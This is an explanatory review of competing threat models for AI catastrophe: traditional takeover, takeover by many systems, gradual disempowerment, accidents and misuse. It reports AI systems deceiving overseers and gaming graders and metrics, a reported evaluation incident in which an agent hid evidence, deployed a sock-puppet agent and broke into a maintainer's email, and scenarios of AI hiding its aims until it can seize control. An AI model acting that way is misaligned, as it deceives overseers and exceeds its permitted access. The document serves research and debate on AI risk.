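# Would a catastrophe from advanced AI come as a takeover or by another route?

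## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers have warned for years that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but they disagree about how. The traditional picture is a takeover, in which an AI overpowers humanity in pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. In rival accounts, the catastrophe comes from many AI systems acting at once, from accidents, from people gradually losing influence over their own affairs, from smaller harms that add up to a collapse, or from people who use AI to seize power or to kill.

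Some experts doubt the whole list. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, called the arguments "sci-fi". Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, admitted in the same month that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

Two stories show how much specific scenarios can differ. In one, a company builds an AI that soon far exceeds any human in ability, partly because it does the research to improve itself. Its aims are not the ones the company intended. It makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps a scenario of this kind, borrowed from a work of fiction.

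The other story comes from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). Businesses hand their correspondence to language models. Households buy humanoid robots, grow fond of them, and campaign for their legal rights. AI politicians prove better at the job than human ones. Robots soon do most of the work and most of the buying, and they outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People protest, but they have no money or votes to back their protests. The machines kill those who turn violent, and most of the rest starve.

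In the second story, people gave up humanity's power gradually, through steps that mostly looked like progress at the time, and no one set out to take it. If AI causes a catastrophe, would it look more like the first story, the second, or neither?

### The terms

A *threat model* is a detailed account of the steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, the Google DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah divides such an account into a development model, which describes how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI then leads to disaster. Chin avoids the phrase because in cybersecurity a threat model implies an attacker. Shah's usage doesn't require one, so it also covers the several routes that involve no attacker.

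An *existential catastrophe*, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses the term in *The precipice*, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody could recover, or a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape. Chin counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, but a disaster many times larger would still fall short of Ord's definition if the survivors could rebuild. Extinction is also hard to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so an argument that AI could cause extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere, not just show that AI could do terrible damage.

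*Misalignment* means that an AI system's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, calls a system misaligned only when it *knowingly* causes harm that the developer did not want. It interprets "knowingly" very broadly, to include an instinctive bias learned in training. But if an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed repair, the paper classes this as a mistake rather than misalignment.

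*Takeover* means that AI systems act to gain control over humanity's future against its will. The requirement that they act to gain control excludes the story of the robots and the solar panels. Much of the literature uses the looser phrase "loss of control", which covers both stories. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, calls loss of control active when AI systems work to undermine human control, and passive when people delegate important decisions to systems too fast or opaque for anyone to oversee properly. The review also notes that the field has no standard terminology, which causes confusion. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control broadly enough to include an AI that is merely unpredictable and has no goal, but then examines the evidence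 only for AI that seeks power.

*Disempowerment* means that people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. A takeover would disempower people, but other things might too. Disempowerment is not by definition an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the best-known step-by-step argument for a takeover, includes the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, the last of six. Sienicki and Sienicki require that the loss of influence be permanent, with no realistic way to restore it. They allow that people might stay alive and even prosper.

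Disempowerment can therefore happen without extinction. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a world in which AI systems run police forces, companies and supply chains, having been rewarded in training for improving figures such as reported crime or wealth on paper. The figures improve, but actual crime may not fall, and people gradually lose real control over resources. Eventually, AI systems pursuing those figures steer society much as large corporations and states do now. Humans may well survive this, but with little say in how society is run.

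Extinction can also happen without a takeover. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, states hand border defence to fleets of tens of millions of drones and program their red lines into the software. One side crosses a red line, the drones counterattack, and the counterattack crosses a more serious one. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult in practice and embarrassing in front of their voters. The war spreads and kills almost everyone, even though the drones did what governments had set them up to do and no AI was trying to gain control.

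### Questions that tell the routes apart

*How fast does it happen?* Speed can be hard to classify because a slow build-up can end in a fast event. Chin gives the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when leading American share indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion of market value, and then rebounded, all in under half an hour. The fall took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years.

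*How many AI systems are involved?* Copies of one system that act together count as one. If the harm results from interactions among many separate systems, there may be no single responsible system to find and switch off.

*Does anything intend the outcome?* An AI, a person, an organisation or a state might intend it, or nothing might. Critch and Tsimerman base their whole classification on this question, and their treatment of the drone war shows where it becomes hard to answer. They classify the war as intentional killing, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. But no government in the story wanted humanity dead. Intending to kill somebody is different from intending to bring about the catastrophe, and the second intent is more useful for separating the routes.

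*Who holds power afterwards?* A coup by a few people with obedient AI and a takeover by AI could look much alike while under way, since both could involve hacked networks and drones. They differ in whether the people or the AI ends up in control.

*Can people reverse it?* The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", which are very different situations. Slow routes leave more time to object, and Jedlička's sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), starts from this point. Jedlička argues that recent gradual scenarios, especially those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which societies rarely do.

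The table gives the usual version of each route. Most have variants that would change an entry or two.

| Route | How fast | How many AI systems | Who or what intends it | Who holds power afterwards | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional takeover | Usually sudden | One, or copies acting as one | The AI | The AI | No, once it can defeat all opposition |
| Takeover by many systems | Sudden or slow | Many | The AI systems | The AI systems, as allies or rivals | Early on, perhaps |
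| Accident | Usually sudden | Any number | Nobody | Whoever survives | Yes, unless the damage is total |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years or decades | Many | Nobody | Institutions that run on AI and no longer need people | Yes at first, then less and less |
| Accumulated smaller harms | Slow erosion, then a quick collapse | Many | Nobody intends the collapse, though people may intend some of the harms | Possibly nobody | Until the trigger |
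| People using AI to seize power or kill | Sudden or slow | Any number, doing as told | A person, group or state | A small group, or nobody after mass killing | A regime may fall; the dead stay dead |

Real events could easily fit more than one row. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which is part takeover and part human crime. Events could also start in the second row and end in the first, if one of many competing systems gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

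### Earlier classifications

Until about 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. They added a third category, *structural* risk, for harm that comes from how a technology changes the situation and incentives people face.

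Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains worked well, and nobody misused them.

An apparent accident can also have a structural cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.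 Zwetsloot and Dafoe count a risk as structural if changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same.

The scheme has no clear place for negligence. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the complaint is that a developer who carelessly releases a dangerous system did not intend the harm, yet "accident" sounds like an excuse. Shah replied that the word need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right about products, but "accident" still covers both an AI that makes mistakes and an AI that works against its makers, which are different problems.

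The Google DeepMind strategy, by Shah and many colleagues including Dafoe, separates the two. It lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary. For structural risks, the strategy uses the 2019 counterfactual test almost unchanged.

Other researchers assumed a takeover and classified the forms it could take. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Clarke and Martin compared seven published takeover scenarios and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. They distinguished outer misalignment, where the training target is a poor stand-in for what people want, from inner misalignment, where the system ends up with a goal other than its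 training target.

They also concluded that the cruder the target, the sooner the situation becomes irreversible. A system that must keep the world looking good to human judges needs great skill before it can take control without making the world look worse to them, while a system whose only target is output just needs to be strong enough that nobody can stop it.

Clarke and Martin used "takeover" for any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, however they came to make them. Their list of takeovers therefore includes Christiano's world of improving crime figures, though no system in it need ever seize anything. In the older literature, two people who both say they expect an AI takeover may have quite different events in mind.

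A survey of AI safety and governance researchers by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, from about the same time, shows that opinion was already divided. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide their probability among the possible forms. On average, they gave 16% to the classic story of a single superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's slow loss of control, and 16% to his companion story, in which many deployed systems seek influence and eventually grab it. They gave 26% to war and misuse and a quarter to "other". These figures are more than five years old and come from people who already took the risk seriously, so they are weak evidence of current opinion. But even this group put most of its probability on routes other than the traditional takeover.

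### Why the form matters

A safeguard against one route may do nothing about another. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users, watch for suspicious requests and guard against theft of the model. These measures help little if the model itself is the danger, so for misalignment they propose better oversight during training and, in case the training fails, treating the system like an employee who might be a spy. Their plan leaves out the other two categories, mistakes and structural risks. They consider mistakes much less likely to cause severe harm, and ordinary safety engineering should reduce them further. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single AI developer is in a poor position to create.

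The two routes also differ in when people could intervene. For a sudden takeover, Chin places the useful measures early, such as halting development when models come close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree, because there may be no chance later. For a gradual loss of control, early measures are hard because the hazard is AI that is good at many jobs, which nearly everyone is trying to build. Most of the work would have to come afterwards, in how societies adopt the systems and how people without paid work get what they need to live.

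## The traditional takeover: one misaligned AI overpowers humanity

The worry that people would get no second chance comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the traditional takeover its standard form. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field that matters. He argues in four steps that such an AI could take over the world in pursuit of almost any goal. His best-known example is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

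### Bostrom's argument

Suppose a company builds an AI to run a factory and gives it the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI then grows far more intelligent than its owners. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so the AI's greater intelligence need not change what it does. It could understand perfectly well that nobody needs so many paperclips and that its owners wanted a modest profit, and still have no motive to stop, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to do what its owners wanted.

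Some philosophers suspect that a mind capable of seizing power could also reflect on its reasons, and would come to care about people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts this among the ways the argument could fail. But the orthogonality thesis only requires that some very capable minds lack such concern. It is limited because it shows that such minds are possible, but not how often anyone would build one.

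The next step is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. The AI will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off or changes its goal to staples, so it has a reason to prevent both. Greater intelligence, better technology, more steel and more money would help it make more paperclips, so it has a reason to seek those too. Since one more paperclip always counts as an improvement, it always has a reason to get more steel. These aims follow from its goal and its ability to plan, even though nobody programmed them.

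The AI then hides its goals. While it is weak, open resistance would get it shut down or retrained, so the best way to maximise paperclips in the long run is to run the factory well and pass every inspection. Bostrom calls the eventual change in behaviour the *treacherous turn*. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals, since a sufficiently clever AI with bad goals would behave the same way.

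In the last step, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage by improving its own design, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Bostrom took seriously the possibility of a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or even hours. If one project gets through that period before its closest rival has started, a single system ends up far ahead of everyone and can stop pretending. It turns the planet into paperclip factories, and even if it doesn't hate anyone, people die because they might interfere or because the factories need what people live on.

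Developers now build their most capable systems by training a neural network on examples and rewards instead of writing in a goal. Any goals the network has emerge from this training, so recent versions of the argument have to explain why training would produce an AI with dangerous goals.

### Carlsmith's premises and his 5%

Carlsmith's 2021 report, written while he was an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into premises that a reader can accept or reject separately. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

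He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
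| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's total was about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

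The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easier to build, and puts the third premise at 10% instead of 40%, gets 1.3%, while putting it at 80% gives just over 10%. Someone who thinks humans could resist, and lowers the fifth premise to 10%, also gets 1.3%.

Even if the first two premises were certain, meaning that companies will build and deploy these systems, the total would rise only to 9.9%. News of rapid AI progress therefore can't by itself move someone from Carlsmith's original figure to the 50% or more that some researchers give. They must also disagree with him about whether AI would seek power or whether people could stop it. A reader who gave every premise 90% would still end up at only 53%.

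Several readers of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* thought its 5% estimate was too low. One pointed out that it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Another worry is that if you split any claim into enough steps and give each a moderate probability, the product will be small whether or not the claim is true. Carlsmith accepted in the comments that this was a real problem, but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

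The total also leaves out takeovers in which one of the premises is false, which is why the Alignment Newsletter treated it as a lower bound. Carlsmith thought these might add a percentage point or two. But his figure also covers more than the traditional takeover. The fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all power-seeking systems, so a takeover by many different AIs would satisfy it too.

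### Would an AI seek power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this problem since long before language models. They compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced a species that enjoys ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They expect training to be just as unpredictable, so a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They think that such an AI, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

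Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. They have a stake in the matter, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that evolution can only adjust the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it resembles a child's learning more than it resembles evolution. They conclude that training does produce what it aims for, just as a child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree.

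This is a good objection to the evolution analogy, but it is incomplete. The child already has human drives, and the neighbours really do disapprove of lending. An AI starts without those drives, and its graders may reward something nobody wanted, so an AI that learns exactly what it was trained to do could still be misaligned.

Another objection, which doesn't depend on how training works, is that an AI could have a goal its makers never intended and still have little use for power. Bales distinguishes narrow goals from broad ones. An AI asked to advise within the next minute on one share trade has a narrow goal, and ruling the world would do almost nothing to help. An AI that wants to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no time limit, has a broad goal, like the paperclip maker. Training might also teach an AI to avoid certain methods whatever its goal, much as most people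 won't steal even when stealing would work.

One reply is that customers want AI that can manage long projects with little supervision, which pushes developers towards building AI with broader goals. Bales adds that if taking control were easy enough, it might be a sensible step even towards a narrow goal, though this assumes very powerful AI. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals, and doubts that they will seek power insatiably. That seems fair, because instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect some power-seeking from any capable planner, but unlimited power-seeking requires a goal that can never be satisfied.

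### Would it hide its aims?

Barnett and colleagues answer the treacherous turn argument with an analogy. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, generosity and a plot to poison everyone explain the cookies equally well, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence of murderous intent. Similarly, millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The theory that AI behaves well only because it is waiting for its chance would also need specific evidence.

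An AI would also find it difficult to hide its aims. It would have to start before it was good at hiding things, so its early attempts should be clumsy enough to catch, and it would have to keep hiding them across an enormous number of conversations.

The reply is that AI systems, unlike most coworkers, sometimes behave differently when someone is checking on them. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This doesn't establish that they have a secret plan, since an AI that had only learned to please examiners would do the same. But either way, developers learn less than they hoped from the test about how the AI will act when nobody is checking, and the treacherous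 turn needs little more than that to begin.

### Could it defeat human resistance?

Bales shows that the common inference from "AI will gain power" to "people will lose it" confuses two kinds of power. *Power to* is the ability to get things done, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who grows rich by curing cancer gains this kind of power, and the patients are better off too. *Power over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, so nobody can have it unless somebody else is subject to it. Instrumental convergence predicts that AI will seek the first kind. Anyone who expects a takeover on that basis has to explain why seeking the first kind would lead to the second, or otherwise leave people worse off.

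Bales finds that an AI might want power over people either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only to an AI of middling strength. A weaker AI can't dominate anyone, while a strong enough one has little reason to control people because it can do all the work better itself and has nothing to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and it may be narrow or not exist.

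An AI inside the zone would also have to weigh attacking people against trading with them. Nations often find it cheaper to buy each other's goods than to invade. If the AI attacked, people would retaliate with AI systems of their own, which would be useful even if they were less advanced. In a multipolar world, where several systems have comparable power, humans could ally with some of them against the attacker. An AI that paid its human workers might get most of what it wanted without these risks.

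Trade is attractive to the stronger party only while the weaker one has something worth buying and can deter theft. People would become less able to do either as AI improved. An AI that neither needed nor feared people could still take the land and energy they depend on. Bales accepts that AI could disempower people by acquiring scarce resources, without aiming to rule anyone. Alliances could also help the AI. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that an AI would recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could spread enough confusion that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the problem was a rogue AI or a government abusing one.

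The outcome also depends on what counts as defeat. Bales distinguishes between people losing influence over the direction of civilisation and losing the ability to build a decent daily life. An AI with a narrow goal might have no reason to cause either. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI remains speculative. The traditional takeover therefore depends heavily on the jump in ability that Bostrom described. Without that jump, an AI that tried to take over would probably risk losing.

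### Would there be warnings?

Barnett and colleagues argue that if AI improves gradually, the first takeover attempts should fail, and people should learn from the failures. They use Microsoft as an example of something that nobody could easily switch off but that can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, where developers could find and fix problems. They add that finding and fixing problems this way has worked so far. OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

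Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the patches are for a different problem. Developers can test their methods only while the AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, but the methods have to work on the first try once it can. They think slow progress wouldn't help, and compare AI to captive dragons that grow up, quickly or slowly, and then "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

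Experience with weak systems does teach developers something, and the dragon story simply assumes that it won't teach them enough. But there is little evidence about how far the lessons carry over to stronger systems. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes roughly this position in a June 2026 podcast interview summarised by Reed (2026). He thinks the AI companies' plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

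People also have to act on warnings. Carlsmith thought it possible that early failures would alarm everyone and companies would still deploy the next system, because the profits are large and a competitor might deploy first. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, correcting a misaligned AI after deployment works only while humans are at least as powerful as it is, and a fix for one level of ability may fail at the next.

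### Forecasts of a takeover within a few years

Carlsmith's deadline was almost fifty years away, but *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is set in the present decade. In it, a leading American company automates its own AI research, and its systems become superhuman within months. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and its AI pretends to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. The AI reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds successor AIs whose reasoning people can read, and they stay under human control.

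Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the scenario seems less wild to people who work at the leading AI companies, because many of them expect something like it. He and his co-authors have since changed their dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that beats the best humans at everything was the end of 2027 when he was writing, and soon moved to the end of 2028, while his colleagues' forecasts ran from 2029 to 2031, according to notes on an interview by TubeGraph. In November 2025 he gave a date of around 2030. These revisions concern when AI might become dangerous and are little evidence about whether it would then take over.

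The most prominent recent warning came from Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He had written in 2019 about slower ways of losing control. In November 2026, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. By this definition, several AI systems could take over together, so he wasn't predicting only the traditional version. He also told the audience that the most likely single cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). By this he meant a takeover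 nobody had intended to allow, not a malfunction in an AI without goals.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that developers use reinforcement learning to make AI agents get as much reward as they can, where the reward is a score for how well the agent did. An agent can raise its score by doing the task properly, but fooling the grader can work too. An agent that learns to care about the score, or about something that usually goes with a high score, then has a reason to get around the people who might mark it down. Christiano worries that such agents would undermine human control, gather power and resources, and hide what they had done. If AI systems also take over AI research, they could become superintelligent within months, before anyone has corrected the problem.

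He gave the audience a real example, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. The code's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the code was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

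This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Nobody asked the agent to deceive anyone, but deception helped with its task. But as far as the account shows, the agent wanted only to complete its challenge, and nothing suggests it would have wanted power afterwards. It was also caught, so the incident fits badly with a takeover in which AI gives no sign of trouble until it strikes, but it fits Carlsmith's version, in which companies see the signs and carry on.

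Christiano's estimates have varied. In September 2026 he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and stressed that these figures didn't come from a precise model. By November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thought the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. In Toronto he estimated the three-year risk at something like 50% if development continued as fast as possible. The September figures are lower partly because they allowed for the chance that people would slow down. But his one-year estimate still rose considerably in two months, which suggests that all of these figures are rough.

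### Can anyone test the argument?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In their account, Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's bad behavior as confirmation that it has alien drives, and its good behavior as only playing a role. The critics also complain that the pair did not predict how easily today's language models could be made to act friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along. They compare the book's method to theology because it involves reasoning at length about all-powerful beings that nobody has observed.

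Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence for alien drives includes Claude attempting blackmail in a test, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all thoroughly human, so these cases support a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

That reply may be correct, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. An AI with superhuman abilities that resorted to blackmail would be dangerous even if its motive were a human one. The argument for a takeover requires an AI whose aims conflict with ours, and many human aims meet that condition.

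Defenders of the argument say that it has led to testable predictions, for example that AI would become general and act as an agent, and that people who expected only narrow tools were wrong. But Barnett and colleagues also expected capable, general AI. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens once AI can overpower people, including whether patching problems will still work, and neither can test its prediction in advance.

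The two views don't necessarily deserve equal confidence. People who are nearly certain of an untested view need an unusually strong argument for it, and an analogy with ice cream isn't strong enough. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children died before six. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 5% or Christiano's 15% against records, as anyone could with Graunt's figure.

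The steps before the takeover are easier to test, though, and more so in Christiano's version than in Yudkowsky and Soares's. If reward training teaches AI to fool its graders, more capable models should find subtler ways of cheating and should behave worse when they believe nobody is grading them. If developers fix the cheating and it stays fixed in much stronger models, his argument becomes much weaker. Barnett and colleagues agree that cheating for reward is a real problem with a clear precedent in existing systems, but they disagree with Christiano about whether it could grow into an attempt to take control.

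### What would prevent it

A takeover of this kind fails if any one of its steps is blocked. The most direct way to block one is to build AI that doesn't want power it shouldn't have. As Patel summarizes Christiano's view, better graders and fixes for cheating should help with the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will help solve the problem while they are still trustworthy enough to do so.

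*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, argues that if companies build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its writers believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this, so even the most pessimistic researchers regard a takeover as avoidable if governments stop anyone from building the AI that would carry it out.

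Christiano makes the narrower proposal that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their algorithmic work. Theft matters because if the United States later concluded that further development was unsafe, it would have to either continue anyway or let the rival that had stolen the technology go ahead alone.

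Bales's analysis suggests another safeguard, keeping any one AI system from getting far ahead of the rest. If several systems had similar abilities, one that tried to seize power would face opponents as strong as itself, and people might be able to play the systems off against each other. This would help against a single paperclip maker, but only if the other systems took humanity's side.

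## Takeover by many AI systems rather than one

Several AI systems of similar ability might keep each other in check, or they might all end up beyond human control. Christiano (2019) described the second possibility in *What failure looks like*. He thought a catastrophe would probably not look like the traditional picture of a takeover.

Christiano expected AI to improve gradually enough for companies and governments to use it almost everywhere before any single system got far ahead. Many systems would then run companies, police forces and armies. None of them could defeat humanity alone, but people would still have lost control if the systems together did most of the work that matters and no longer served human purposes. If progress were fast enough, he expected something closer to the traditional picture of a takeover by one system, because the same problems would arise inside one AI lab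 before the systems had spread.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on the sudden jump in ability, which is one of the more doubtful steps in Bostrom's. But its proponents have to explain why many separate systems would all fail people, perhaps at the same time.

### Targets that drift from their purpose

Trial and error works only when someone can measure success. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but if it wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, nobody can measure which messages succeed. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano thinks AI will strengthen this bias because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

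One of his examples is law enforcement. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 800, and it asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. The system recommends more patrols, which prevent 100 burglaries, and reports fall to 720. It then tries a longer reporting form. The share of victims who report drops from 80% to 60%, so the 900 remaining burglaries produce only 540 reports. The form has cut reports by 180, compared with 80 for the patrols, and it costs almost nothing. The next year, the system recommends dropping the patrols and making the form even longer. Burglaries go back up to 1,000, but only half the victims report them, so the official figure falls again, to 500.

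The city might notice and add a survey asking people whether they feel safe. The system could then raise its score by hiding police failures. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while, until the arrangement becomes too complicated for people to repair and they hand that job to AI too, with its own measurable target.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he gives some reasons why people would lose track. There would be very many systems, and they would think very quickly and have seen far more data about their field than any person. Today, someone who deploys an AI often has to understand it quite well, but AI could end up doing that work too.

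Other institutions would drift in similar ways. Companies would pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who tried to do good with their money would have advisers who only made them think they had succeeded. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

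People have long set bad targets, and they often notice the problem. In the burglary example, a survey asking households whether they had been burgled would expose the trick, and AI could make such surveys cheaper. Christiano's argument therefore depends on AI learning to game measurements faster than it helps people improve them. His worry seems stronger where results are harder to check. Burglary victims know they were burgled, but it is much harder to tell whether a law has made the country better or whether an adviser has given an investor an honest picture.

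### Systems that seek influence

The second half of Christiano's post describes a sudden breakdown, "going out with a bang". Some things, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. Unless something suppresses them, they come to dominate the systems they are part of.

Machine learning could produce more systems that seek influence. Training tries out an enormous number of policies, meaning ways of deciding what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence could score as well as one aimed only at doing the job, for the same reason that Bostrom's factory AI passes its inspections.

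Christiano said he did not know how often influence-seeking would appear. Many goals would give a system reason to seek influence, as instrumental convergence implies, and the goal the developers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes a policy in small steps, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough for seeking influence to help it. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

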